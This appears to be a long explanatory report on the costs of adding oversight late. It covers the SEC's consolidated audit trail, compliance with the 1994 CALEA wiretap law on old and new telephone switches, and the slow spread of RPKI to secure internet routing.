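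Building the trail late did add the cost of running old and new systems together. Brokers reported to both the Nasdaq trail and the CAT for a time, and they still answer blue-sheet requests. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, complains in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that firms report much of the same information twice and that the older system is less secure. An early trail would have had fewer systems to replace, but it would eventually have needed replacing too, with another period of double reporting.

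### Who decides and who pays

Governance probably also explains part of the overrun. A committee runs the CAT, and each exchange or association has one voting member on it. FINRA objects that four groups of affiliated exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everyone else. Brokers have seats only on an advisory committee. The SEC could not easily give them votes, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law doesn't allow outsiders to vote on this kind of committee.

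SIFMA argues that the arrangement gives nobody enough reason to save money, because brokers pay most of the bill but have no say in it, and the SEC uses the data without paying for it. SIFMA represents firms that pay the bill, but the budgets offer some support for its argument. Spending planned for 2026 is about 37% below the first budget for 2025, and SIFMA puts it lower still, at about $147 million by March. There is no sign that trading shrank by nearly as much.

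In September 2025, the SEC allowed the exchanges to scale back some of the CAT's functions. Among other changes, they no longer had to link public price data to the orders in the trail. Some of the earlier spending had therefore bought a capability that regulators later decided they could do without, so the savings don't prove that the spending was wasteful. If the people who ordered that capability had also been paying for it, they might have made that decision sooner.

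Waiting made it harder to get so many organisations to agree, which was part of the difficulty, though poor incentives could have affected a system of any age. In 1996, one order to one association was enough to start a trail for Nasdaq shares. By 2012, the SEC needed a joint plan from many competing exchanges, and new ones kept opening while they negotiated. An early trail would not have stopped new exchanges from opening, but each could have joined a system that already had rules.

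Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the SEC's plan for funding the audit trail in court. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court struck the plan down in July 2025 but suspended the decision to give the SEC time for an economic analysis. In March 2026, the SEC (2026) approved a revised plan that splits the cost into equal thirds, paid by the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers acting for buyers, and the brokers acting for sellers. Exchanges may not set a fee that passes their own third directly to brokers. The plan is temporary, because it forbids billing brokers after March 2028. The association and others were back in court the same month the SEC approved it.

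On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 613 and running the system itself. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data straight to the SEC or an organisation it appoints, and Congress would fund the system. The American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, as did SIFMA (*SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, Traders Magazine, 2026). FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe had already supported congressional funding. Legis1 reports that Nasdaq and Cboe also want all exchanges to have equal access to the data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

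The main argument for the change is that it would impose more discipline on spending. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release* argues that Congress would examine the CAT's costs along with the rest of the SEC's budget, and that taxpayers would pay no more. The SEC already recovers its budget through fees on share sales, so investors would presumably go on paying indirectly.

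Randall (2026) writes in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the plan would cut costs by more than $100 million a year. The budget had already fallen by almost exactly that amount between the first 2025 figure and March 2026, so this may not be a new saving. Putting one body in charge would give the audit trail a control point that the committee never had, but it would not slow the growth in options quotes.

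### The dispute over names

The SEC's original plan for the CAT included the customer's identity, as Brady's task force had wanted. Critics objected that a government agency could then look up what millions of ordinary investors bought and sold, without suspecting them of wrongdoing. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, compared the system to something from a "dystopian surveillance state". In a class action in Texas, investors question whether the SEC had the authority to order the CAT.

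The SEC relaxed its demand for customers' personal details in stages. In March 2020, it excused the exchanges from collecting individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it also excused them from collecting the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. A January 2026 order made these exemptions permanent and let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers, because the CAT assigns each customer a code. To learn who the customer is, they have to ask a broker, often through a blue sheet.

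Schiffrin considers the comparison with a surveillance state absurd. The database is large because the market is large, and brokers and exchanges held the same records before it existed. He accepts that the data need strong protection and that the CAT has cost more than expected, but sees neither as a reason to abolish it.

His point about existing records is only partly convincing. When records are spread across thousands of firms and share no key fields, thieves and inquisitive officials have as much trouble joining them as honest investigators do, and a linked database removes that obstacle for all of them. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". SIFMA still worries about the database even though names have been removed, because it understands that regulators can download large parts of the data into other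 systems, which could also be breached.

An audit trail built in 1988 with customers' names in it would have raised the same concerns, although the law and public opinion might have been more favorable to it then.

### What the missing trail cost

The trillion dollars that briefly disappeared in the flash crash is a poor measure of the harm from having no trail. Most of the value came back the same day, and the CAT could not have stopped the fall because it receives its data the next morning. The SEC dropped the requirement for real-time reporting in 2012, although Schiffrin repeats descriptions of the CAT as a real-time feed. Regulators also acted without waiting for a trail. In June 2010, while staff were still reconstructing the crash, the SEC approved automatic trading pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far too fast.

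A finished CAT would have shortened the investigation, though perhaps by less than its supporters imply. The joint report traced the start of the fall to a large automated sale of stock-index futures. The CAT covers shares and options but not futures, which have a different regulator. Investigators would still have had to combine two sets of records, the same problem Brady's task force identified after 1987.

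The trail is more obviously useful against fraud. Some traders place orders they intend to cancel, to give others a false impression of demand. This practice, called spoofing, can't be detected from blue sheets because they don't show cancelled orders. In December 2022, the SEC charged two people over an alleged $47 million scheme in which one of them traded ahead of large orders by the other's employer. The SEC said its staff had used the CAT to find the trades. Regulators were therefore benefiting from the CAT nineteen months before it was completed in 2024. Nobody knows how many similar schemes went unnoticed in the 1990s and 2000s.

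### Cheaper ways of adding oversight late

While the exchanges were still planning the CAT, the SEC bought a much smaller system called MIDAS. It hired a trading firm, Tradeworx, in 2012 and was using MIDAS by early 2013. Press reports at the time put the price at about $2.5 million a year, roughly a hundredth of the CAT's first budget for 2025.

MIDAS was quick and cheap because it reused existing data. Exchanges sell detailed electronic feeds of their quotes and trades, and MIDAS collects these along with the public feeds so that SEC staff can analyse them together. No broker had to change its software. Years earlier, for commercial reasons, the exchanges had built most of the systems needed to observe trading.

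The two systems don't have the same capabilities, however. An exchange's feed tracks an order only from when it reaches that exchange. According to the SEC, even combining such feeds can't show an order's full history, from the investor's instruction, through the brokers who routed it, to its execution or cancellation. MIDAS can help show how prices and quotes moved during a crash, but it can't show whether orders on two exchanges came from the same customer, which fraud investigators often want to know.

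The exchanges later chose Thesys, an affiliate of Tradeworx, to build the CAT, and replaced Thesys with FINRA in 2019. Experience with the cheap system evidently did not make the CAT easy to build. Collecting existing feeds required contracts with a few suppliers, whereas linking every order required thousands of firms to report consistently and a committee of competitors to agree on how.

European regulators made another limited addition to markets that were already electronic. A 2013 German law on high-frequency trading requires traders to label algorithm-generated orders and identify the algorithm. The European Union's MiFID II rules have applied a similar requirement across the member states since January 2018. Each label is a short code in the order message, which the exchange receives anyway.

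The exchange is a convenient place to enforce such a rule, because firms that want to trade there have to follow its rulebook. Firms had to give their algorithms codes and adapt their software, but nobody had to build a central database first. If a market suddenly behaves strangely, the exchange can see which firm's program sent the orders and ask the firm about it. However, the exchange relies on firms to label their orders honestly, and an algorithm's label does not by itself connect an order on one exchange with a related order on another.

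## What does the 1994 US wiretap law show about old and new telephone equipment?

In October 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA, which requires telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. It set the same technical requirements for equipment already in use on 1 January 1995 and equipment installed later, but the government was to pay for changing the older equipment and the companies for the newer. The law is therefore probably the nearest thing to a comparison of early and late installation within one system.

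*The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, reports that five landline companies said all their newer equipment complied with the law, but only 39% of their older equipment did. Much of that gap probably reflects who had to pay for compliance rather than how hard the old equipment was to change.

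### Why wiretaps were failing

For most of the telephone's history, police tapped a line by attaching a listening device to its wires. This was simple and inexpensive, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a study for Congress. By the 1980s, telephone companies were replacing their electrical switches, the machines that connect calls, with specialised computers. If a suspect used one of these new switches to forward incoming calls to a friend's flat, the calls never reached the suspect's line, so a device attached there did not record them.

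Digital switching caused only some of the problems. Call forwarding had long existed on older networks too, and mobile phones caused many of the difficulties, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). The FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which technology had hindered surveillance. In 54, a mobile network could not handle enough taps at once. In 33, police could not capture the digits a suspect dialled and the sound of the call at the same time. Speed dialling, voice dialling and call waiting accounted for 20 more, and call forwarding for 10.

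The telephone system was also no longer under one company's control. Until 1984, AT&T set the national system's standards and built or approved its equipment, and police could settle problems one at a time with the local monopoly. An antitrust settlement then separated AT&T from its regional companies, and police faced a growing number of carriers (companies that carry calls for the public), each with its own plans and equipment. The digital share of the major companies' switches rose from nearly half in 1989 to 80% in 1993, so many digital switches were already installed when Congress acted in 1994.

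### What the law required

The law required carriers to be able to isolate a single customer's calls and the numbers at each end of them, and to deliver both to police at another site without alerting the customer or exposing other people's conversations. A carrier employee had to switch on each tap. Police could not dictate how carriers designed their equipment, and Congress dropped an earlier proposal to ban any service that police could not tap. The law also exempted internet providers.

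Congress authorised $500 million for modifying older equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment describes that sum as a compromise between widely differing industry and police estimates, which were generally not based on formal engineering analysis. If the government did not pay for the modifications, the U.S. Code treated older equipment as compliant "until the equipment, facility, or service is replaced or significantly upgraded", so a carrier could lawfully leave an old switch unmodified until then.

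The FBI, which ran the programme, confirmed this in *Implementation of Section 109 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1997), stating that carriers were "in no way obligated to expend funds" on eligible equipment before signing a payment agreement. In the Federal Register a year later, officials were still discussing the phrase about significant upgrades.

Carriers had to pay to make newer equipment comply unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, found that they could not reasonably do so. As of 2006, the FCC had never granted this relief.

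In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment warned that if public money ran short, each carrier would replace its old switches according to its own business plans. This could leave "islands of capability" among networks that police could not tap in the new way.

### New equipment was late too

Manufacturers could not build interception into every switch they sold from January 1995 because nobody had agreed on what to build, which makes the comparison between old and new equipment less clean. When Congress's auditors checked in April 1996, the FBI had not finished its list of requirements, as GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996) records. No carrier had modified anything, and the government had not paid anyone.

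Congress had given the industry the leading role in writing the technical standard. The FBI set out what it wanted in June 1996, but the standard an industry group published in December 1997 left some of it out. In March 1998, the Justice Department asked the FCC to add nine capabilities, which became known as the punch list. They included hearing a conference call that a suspect had set up and receiving digits that the suspect dialled after a call connected.

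In September 1998, the FCC moved the original deadline of October 1998 to 30 June 2000 for newer equipment, because carriers could not yet obtain technology that met even the industry's version of the standard. In August 1999, the FCC required six of the nine extra capabilities. According to *House Members Urge FCC to Provide CALEA Cost Data* (Gregson, 1999), four members of the House Judiciary Committee had already asked the FCC to take the cost of the standards into account.

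The industry went to court, and in August 2000 the court sent four of the capabilities back to the FCC. The FCC reaffirmed all six in April 2002 and set a deadline of 30 June that year. Meanwhile, carriers obtained hundreds of extensions, first to 2002 and then to 2004. In 2004 they began asking for extensions to 2006.

One group of carriers estimated that the industry's standard already provided about 95% of what the law required, so the litigation concerned roughly the last 5%. The Inspector General still considers the litigation the main reason landline equipment was delayed. Representatives of one carrier thought the FBI might have done better to get a basic standard approved and add to it later. The FBI replied that its needs were well known and that the law allowed the industry to decide what police needed.

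The audit therefore counts a switch installed in 1996 as newer, although it connected calls for years before it had interception software. Much of the newer equipment was also retrofitted, though its owners knew in advance that it would have to be. Even a quick agreement would not have avoided all of this retrofitting, because interception software generally took 18 to 24 months to develop, one carrier told the auditors.

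### What the auditors found

By 2006, after ten years and more than $450 million, the FBI estimated that 10% to 20% of landline switches complied, meaning that their interception software was active. For mobile networks, it estimated about 50% of older switches and 90% of newer ones. The Inspector General also asked five landline carriers for their own figures:

| Carrier | Older switches | Compliant | Share | Newer switches | Compliant |
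|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 0 | 0% | 300 | 300 |
| B | 634 | 634 | 100% | 113 | 113 |
| C | not known | not known | not known | 270 | 270 |
| D | 1,311 | 989 | 75% | 380 | 380 |
| E | 290 | 1 | 0.3% | 222 | 222 |
| Total | 4,135 | 1,624 | 39% | 1,285 | 1,285 |

Carrier C had inherited many of its switches from other companies and thought that some might date from before 1995.

Every carrier's newer switches all complied, while the share of older switches that complied ranged from none to all, depending on the carrier. Carrier A owned about three quarters of the older switches that did not comply, and without it, 73% of older switches would have complied. Carrier B converted all 634 of its older switches, so age did not make them nearly impossible to convert. The carriers probably used different models, but the pattern suggests that something other than age determined much of the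 outcome.

Neither set of figures is very reliable. The FBI's percentages appeared in an audit from April 2004, so they were at least two years old. The FBI based its estimates partly on the assumption that carriers had complied if they stopped asking for extensions. States license carriers, so nobody knew how many there were, and carriers didn't have to report which switches complied. The five carriers said they had converted 54% of all their switches, far more than the FBI's 10% to 20%, so either the FBI's estimate was badly wrong or these five were far from typical.

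Installing compliant software also did not guarantee that police could get a wiretap. The Inspector General's follow-up audit, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), describes an FBI survey in which 258 carriers answered questions about 3,858 switches. Police could not have obtained a compliant wiretap from 1,530 of them, or nearly 40%. Most of the shortfall came from people and procedures rather than equipment. On 1,210 of the 1,530 switches, the software was installed and active, but the carrier had not trained its staff or had otherwise failed to make the capability available.

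### Why older switches stayed unconverted

The law gave carriers a reason to wait. Those with unconverted older switches told the auditors they were waiting for payment before starting or finishing the work. Carrier B had either finished without waiting or found the money elsewhere, and the auditors don't explain why. The FBI never took a carrier to court, because the older equipment was legally compliant and extensions covered the newer equipment.

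Most of the money went to manufacturers rather than carriers. According to the 2008 audit, about $459 million had been spent by the end of 2007, of which $451.7 million paid for software licences and only $7.5 million for installing, activating and testing the software. The FBI had bought the licences centrally to get a volume discount, but it began negotiating activation with four large carriers only in 2003 or 2004. It agreed terms with Verizon and BellSouth in 2005, while staff turnover at a third carrier delayed talks. The fourth asked for $170 million, which was more than the FBI had left and which it considered completely unjustified.

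Much of the compliance on mobile networks came from replacing old equipment. The three mobile carriers that the auditors interviewed had 872 switches, none from before 1995, and reported that all of them complied. Landline companies kept their equipment longer, and about three quarters of the switches at the five carriers in the table still predated 1995. A requirement that applies only to new purchases soon covers a whole network if the equipment is replaced every few years, but it can take decades if the equipment lasts that long.

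The case supports the claim that oversight covers less when it is installed late. But Congress had exempted old equipment unless someone paid to modify it, and a law with a firm deadline and prompt payment might have closed much of the gap.

### What it cost to convert a switch

The 2006 audit contains a few prices, which are needed because compliance rates don't show whether an old switch costs more to convert than a new one. One landline carrier reported spending nearly $24,000 on each of 747 switches, and another over $33,000 on each of 222. The auditors did not name either carrier, but 747 matches the number of old and new switches combined at carrier B, and 222 matches the number of newer ones at carrier E.

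If that match is right, B's average mostly reflects older switches and E's reflects only newer ones. B spent about $17.9 million in total. Even if its newer switches had cost nothing, the older ones would have averaged about $28,300 each, less than E's average for newer switches.

That doesn't prove that older switches were cheaper. The Inspector General did not check these figures and warns that carriers' networks differ too much for a direct comparison. E also had fewer switches over which to spread fixed costs such as training and security. Both reported totals would result if each carrier had fixed costs of $2.8 million and paid about $20,000 per switch, old or new. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with older switches costing much more than newer ones. Newer equipment was also expensive for other carriers. Two mobile carriers with virtually no older equipment said they had spent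 about $14 million and $40 million.

Under its own agreements, the FBI paid about $2,530 for each older switch at Verizon and $2,410 at BellSouth, roughly a tenth of what B and E reported. The difference is partly due to the FBI's refusal to cover some of Verizon's operating and support costs. The auditors could not judge whether the payments were reasonable, because the FBI had no independent cost data or competing offers to compare them with.

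Urgency seems to have raised the price much more than the age of the equipment did. To prepare for the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, the FBI signed a $6.2 million agreement with the carrier Qwest, according to the Inspector General. The agreement covered 29 switches at about $214,000 each, some 85 times the price at Verizon. It also called for a technical plan to carry the intercepted calls to police, so the two prices aren't fully comparable. But the FBI had a fixed deadline and a single supplier, which put it in a weak bargaining position, as they would anyone who has to add oversight in a hurry.

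The software licences are the hardest cost to assign because carriers could use the software on both old and new switches. Money that Congress had set aside for old equipment therefore also subsidised new equipment. Most of the expense did not come from passing the law late, since someone would have had to write the software whenever it passed.

Adding interception software late may still have raised its price. A carrier that already owns a Nortel switch has to get the software from Nortel, and can no longer refuse to buy the switch without it. The FBI negotiated prices substantially below the manufacturers' first offers, but the manufacturers would not provide adequate cost data, and the Inspector General never gave an opinion on whether the final prices were reasonable.

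The government also spent about $93 million on administering the programme and over $40 million on improvised ways of tapping switches that had no proper software. The $40 million is the clearest cost of delay in the accounts, since police would not have needed most of the improvised methods if the software had been ready. None of these figures includes the damage from intruders who misuse interception systems.

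### How much the missing coverage mattered

Police could still order a traditional wiretap on a landline whose switch had not been converted, but it lacked the additional features. According to four landline carriers in areas with a lot of surveillance, the share of court orders they received from 2002 to 2004 that required those features ranged from under 1% to about 6%. Some agencies told the auditors that demand might have been higher if the features had been cheaper and more widely available.

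By 2004, most surveillance had moved to mobile phones. Portable devices accounted for 88% of the wiretaps that courts authorised that year, compared with 5% for homes and 2% for businesses. The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed interceptions, none of them on a landline. Sixteen involved push-to-talk, a new walkie-talkie service on mobile phones. Carriers had launched it without any means of interception, although the 1994 law required new services to be ready for wiretaps.

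The Inspector General therefore asked the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on old landline switches. Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007, and by the end of that year the fund held $5,037. The decision to stop looks sensible, because the old switches were becoming less important and the money would have bought coverage that police seldom used. Few people could have been sure of this in 1994, when landlines still carried most calls.

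Where the software worked, it saved time. Before, carrier staff and police both had to be at the switch during a tap, and police sometimes waited several weeks for the data. With the new software, a carrier could set up a tap from a central office, often within a day.

But police paid far more for each tap: about $2,200 for one with the new features, compared with about $250 for a traditional one. Of the 82 agencies that told the auditors they carried out electronic surveillance, 31 said that carriers' charges limited how many taps they ran. One carrier said that most of its charges were for overtime and to recover hardware and software costs. The Justice Department argued that carriers had no legal right to use these charges to recover the cost of complying with the law. Carriers did not itemise their bills, so the auditors could not tell how much of the cost of newer equipment the government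 was paying through these fees.

Some of the expense arose because the original requirements did not specify how carriers should deliver intercepted calls. Two carriers told a California agency that it would need a dedicated high-capacity line to each of their switches. There were about 225 switches in the agency's area, so installation alone would have cost it roughly $292,500. The agency used traditional taps instead, although both carriers counted as compliant.

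### Broadband and internet telephony

Congress exempted internet providers in 1994, when few people made calls over the internet, but it let the FCC extend the law to services that replaced a substantial part of the local telephone network. By 2004, internet telephony was growing quickly, and the Justice Department asked the FCC to act. In 2005, the FCC extended the law to broadband providers that run their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. These companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

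There was still no settled standard. Internet engineers had refused to design their protocols for wiretapping, and the FBI had withdrawn from active work on the telephone industry's standard for mobile data after other members rejected several of its proposals. The FCC let carriers hire specialist contractors, known as trusted third parties, to handle wiretaps.

One internet telephone company told the auditors that such a contract would cost it about $100,000 for development, $14,000 to $15,000 a month, and $2,000 for each interception. The first year would cost at least $268,000, not counting any interceptions or the company's own programmers' time. That is a small sum for a large carrier, but a new company with few customers would have to pay about the same. None of the internet telephone companies that the auditors interviewed had yet received a wiretap request.

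Another company was building interception into an internet telephone service that was still in testing. This is the clearest example of early installation in the 2006 audit, but the auditors did not record the cost.

Cost estimates for the whole extension varied widely. In 2005, experts working for US universities estimated that new switches and routers would cost $7 billion or more for campuses alone, not counting installation or staff. The government replied in court that the law would apply only at the point where a private campus network connects to the public internet. On that reading, a university might have to change a few machines rather than every router, so the $7 billion estimate is better evidence of how unclear the requirement was than of what anyone had to spend. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006.

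The FCC also decided that carriers would generally bear the cost for anything installed after 1 January 1995, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* adds that the FCC declined to create a national surcharge to cover it. Only equipment installed before 25 October 1998 could qualify for an extension. A broadband company that had bought its equipment in 2001, when the law did not apply to it, therefore received neither public money nor extra time. Congress, by contrast, had offered in 1994 to pay for equipment already in use when it imposed the new duty. The FCC's approach did not make the retrofit cheaper, but it gave carriers no reason to wait for government money.

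## Why is internet routing still being secured decades after it became indispensable?

The telephone companies subject to the 1994 wiretap law answered to one government. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks around the world, and nobody can order all of them to change. Since about 1995, outsiders have been able to watch how these networks direct traffic, at very little cost. Checks on whether a network has any right to the traffic it attracts have taken much longer to put in place. Engineers proposed a method in 1997, but in July 2026 about a third of address blocks in IPv4, the older and still common format, lacked the signed record that even the simplest check needs.

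### How networks find each other

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. Suppose network A, a web host, holds a block of 1,024 addresses. Network B, a carrier, connects A to network C, which serves homes. A announces the block to B, which adds its own number to the announcement and passes it to C. C's customers can then reach A's websites through B.

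These messages don't prove that A holds the addresses. If C announces the same block to B by mistake, B has two routes to choose from. Networks usually choose by price and by the number of networks along the route, as Goldberg (2014) explains in *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?* The result is worse if C announces only 256 of A's addresses, because routers follow the announcement for the smallest block that contains an address. B then sends all its traffic for those 256 addresses to C.

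On 25 April 1997, a provider whose network had the number 7007 accidentally advertised itself as the source of routes to much of the internet. *7007 Explanation and Apology* (Bono, 1997) reports that the company's router accepted 23,000 routes from a customer without filtering them. For reasons nobody had yet worked out, the router split them into more than 73,000 smaller blocks and erased the paths, which made them all appear to originate from network 7007. An alarm went off because the list of routes was too long, and the company cut the router's link to the carrier Sprint within 15 minutes of the first bad route. Half an hour later, staff unplugged everything. Sprint's network still kept passing on the false routes, and other providers were still phoning at 4:45 p.m. The company had good monitoring and full control of its own equipment, but it could not withdraw the false routes that other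 networks had already copied.

The best-known incident began on 24 February 2008, after the Pakistani authorities demanded that providers block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced to networks inside the country that it was the route to 256 of YouTube's 1,024 addresses, so that it could discard the traffic. The announcement leaked to PCCW, an international carrier, which accepted it and passed it on. According to Goldberg, YouTube traffic from at least two thirds of the internet was soon going to Pakistan, and engineers at several companies had to correct the routes by hand.

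### Watching cost little

Researchers monitor internet routing with collectors, computers that receive a network's routing announcements as a neighbouring network would but carry no traffic. The University of Oregon's RouteViews project started around 1995, when one operator lent the project's founder a connection to a single router. Meyer recalls in *RouteViews Futures* that more networks joined, researchers asked for the data, and the project became a public utility. It began archiving the data in 1997 and now has about 40 collectors around the world, according to the internet research group CAIDA.

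RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe, runs a similar service. In 2008 it was collecting records from roughly 600 networks at 16 exchange points. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* used these records to reconstruct how Pakistan Telecom's announcement had spread.

Like the SEC's MIDAS system for stock trading, the collectors were easy to add because they reuse messages that somebody was already sending. Nobody had to change the protocol, and each network could decide whether to take part. RouteViews also started two years before the 1997 incident, so it did not take a disaster to prompt it. It is nearly a counterexample to the claim that monitoring is hard to add late, although people depended on the internet much less in 1995 than they do today, and collectors record only the routes that reach the volunteer networks.

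The collectors show which routes networks announce, but not whether an announcement is legitimate. Companies often announce one block of addresses from several networks for good reasons, and Goldberg notes that sometimes only the holder of the addresses can be sure that someone has hijacked them. Even when people are certain of the diagnosis, it only helps them work out whom to contact.

### How the later check works

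Since the late 1990s, some carriers have kept a list of each customer's addresses and discarded the customer's announcements of any others. PCCW could have stopped the YouTube incident this way. But the method works only on customers, who have few enough addresses to list. In April 2010, China Telecom falsely announced about 15% of the internet's address blocks for 18 minutes. Its announcements reached AT&T over a link between peer networks, where carriers don't normally use such lists.

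The newer check, which can be applied to any neighbour, uses a system of signed records called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, or RPKI. It works in four steps:

1. A registry gives network A a certificate that ties its block of addresses to a cryptographic key.
2. A uses the key to sign a Route Origin Authorization, a statement of which network may announce the block and how small the announced pieces may be.
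3. Other networks run software that regularly downloads these statements, checks the signatures, and gives their routers a list of the results.
4. The routers compare each incoming announcement with the list.

An announcement that matches a signed statement is valid. If a statement covers the addresses but names a different network, or the announced piece is too small, the announcement is invalid and the router can reject it. If no statement covers the addresses, the router normally accepts the announcement, because the holder may not have signed one yet.

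In the three-network example, B would reject C's announcement because A's signed statement names only A. The check would also have caught the false routes of 1997 and 2008, which both named the wrong network as the source. It doesn't change BGP's messages or require routers to do cryptography. But it protects an address block only if the holder signs a statement and other networks reject routes that contradict it, and each organisation decides separately whether to do its part.

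### How far it has spread

The first major proposal, S-BGP, dates from 1997, according to *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Goldberg and Schapira, 2011). It would have required every network along a path to sign each announcement, which was more ambitious than RPKI's check of the source. The internet's standards body published the main RPKI standards around 2012. Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024) report in *RPKI* that only about a dozen providers had tried the system by 2013, mostly in test settings, and that the software consisted largely of research prototypes for several more years. In 2014, signed statements covered about 4% of routes.

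The share of valid IPv4 routes grew later. It was 14% in 2019, according to LACNIC, the Latin American registry, and passed half on 1 May 2024, as Madory and Snijders (2024) report in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*. It reached 60.3% in February 2026, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) by APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific. In the newest count, on 26 July 2026, the network operator Hurricane Electric found signed statements for 65.6% of IPv4 blocks, as Ipregistry reports in *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026).

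Rejection of invalid routes lags far behind signing. In February 2026, it protected only 26.6% of the points from which APNIC measures the internet. The figure was 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) reports that Indonesia's signed share rose from 66% to 90% in three months of 2025, but only about 22% of its networks were rejecting invalid routes.

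### Why it took so long

Each network often has little work to do. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found in *ru-RPKI-ready* that holders of the IPv4 blocks nobody had signed for could cover 47% of them with minimal technical effort. Ten organisations alone could have raised worldwide IPv4 coverage by 7%.

But signing routes achieves nothing unless other networks reject invalid ones, and a network that does reject them achieves little until others have signed. A network that started rejecting in 2014 could check only about one route in 25. The mismatch between who did the work and who benefited was worse with the older customer lists, because the carrier that kept a list was protecting other people. YouTube and its viewers suffered from the 2008 incident, but only PCCW could have stopped it with a list.

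Signing whole paths, as S-BGP required, makes the problem much harder, because a network can't verify a path unless every network along it has signed. If half of all networks signed, scattered at random, and a typical path crossed four networks, only one path in 16 would be fully signed. Even if 90% signed, about a third of paths would still include at least one network that hadn't.

*Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulates how secure versions of BGP, the internet's routing protocol, might spread. The simulation starts with a few networks that have already adopted a secure protocol. In each round, every other network adopts it if the immediate gain in security exceeds a fixed cost, and each new adopter raises the gain for the rest. If the cost is below a sharp threshold, every network adopts the protocol, and if it is above, almost none do.

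The model explains how a useful system can stall for years. It fits the later history of RPKI less well, because Madory and Snijders found that the signed share had risen at a remarkably steady rate for four years. One likely reason is that Chan and colleagues gave every network the same cost. If costs and benefits vary, adoption can become worthwhile for one network after another.

Gill and colleagues tried to get around the problem by giving carriers a financial reason to adopt path checking instead of a security one. In their model, a network that has adopted it prefers a signed route only when the alternatives are otherwise equally good. Carriers that sign therefore draw paying traffic from carriers that don't. If adoption costs little, five to ten well-connected early adopters are enough to get most of the others to follow, but some carriers could gain by switching the system off again.

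Randy Bush, a network operator, doubted this. In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (2011), he objected that the model assumes carriers prefer routes through their customers, when several of the largest had preferred routes through their peers for decades. He also asked whether operators would think preventing more incidents like YouTube's was worth making their routing depend on the registries.

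Even a large minority of adopters might gain little from path checking. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks, assuming that every network already checked the source of each route. They drew on a survey that asked 100 operators how they would rank security when choosing a route. Only 10% would rank it first, 20% would rank it below cost alone, and 41% would rank it below both cost and path length. The rest didn't answer.

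If a network ranks route length above security, an attacker can divert its traffic by offering a shorter, unsigned route, even when a signed route is available. Under the most popular ranking, partial deployment of path checking added little protection beyond what checking the source already provided, and adoption by the largest carriers did almost nothing to stop these attacks. Large partial deployments worked very well when networks put security first, but few operators said they would.

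### Mistakes that cut off real traffic

According to APNIC, operators sign routes first because signing is low-risk and the tools are good, but they put off rejecting routes because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. A carrier that rejects a customer's real route because of a clerical error gets the complaint itself, whereas one that lets through a false route shares the blame with every other carrier that did.

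The fear is reasonable. In January 2024, a hacker logged in to Orange España's account at its registry with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its signed statements so that many of its real routes became invalid. During the attack, one of the routes was visible from fewer than 20% of observation points. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes how a mistake in a statement covering North Korea's four IPv4 routes took the country's small internet offline. Neither the attack nor the mistake would have done much damage in 2014, when few networks rejected invalid routes.

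Less dramatic errors are common. In *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes*, Li finds thousands of routes that remain invalid, often because a company has leased out its addresses or buys its connections through an intermediary. For two in five of the affected address blocks, delays rise by more than a tenth of a second.

RPKI's designers let it fail open to avoid outages. If a router loses contact with the software that checks signatures, it eventually goes back to accepting routes without the check. Schulmann and colleagues also found that one of the four main checking programs rejected Amazon's records because of an optional field that the standard didn't mention. Networks using that program had no protection against hijacks of more than 6,000 Amazon address blocks. The researchers conclude that RPKI is still less mature than the White House said it was in September 2024, when it recommended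 the technology for all US networks.

Legal concerns were another obstacle. The North American registry worried that people would sue it over errors in the data, so it required users to accept a long agreement, which some carriers refused to do. As a result, networks that reject invalid routes are slightly less likely to receive statements from that registry, so its members get somewhat less protection.

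### Who could speed it up

A small group of large carriers did the most to speed up progress. By April 2024, all but one of the carriers big enough to reach the whole internet without paying anyone else were rejecting invalid routes. When such a carrier rejects a route, networks that depend on that carrier don't receive the route either, even if they don't check routes themselves. The share of networks that reject invalid routes therefore understates how many are protected.

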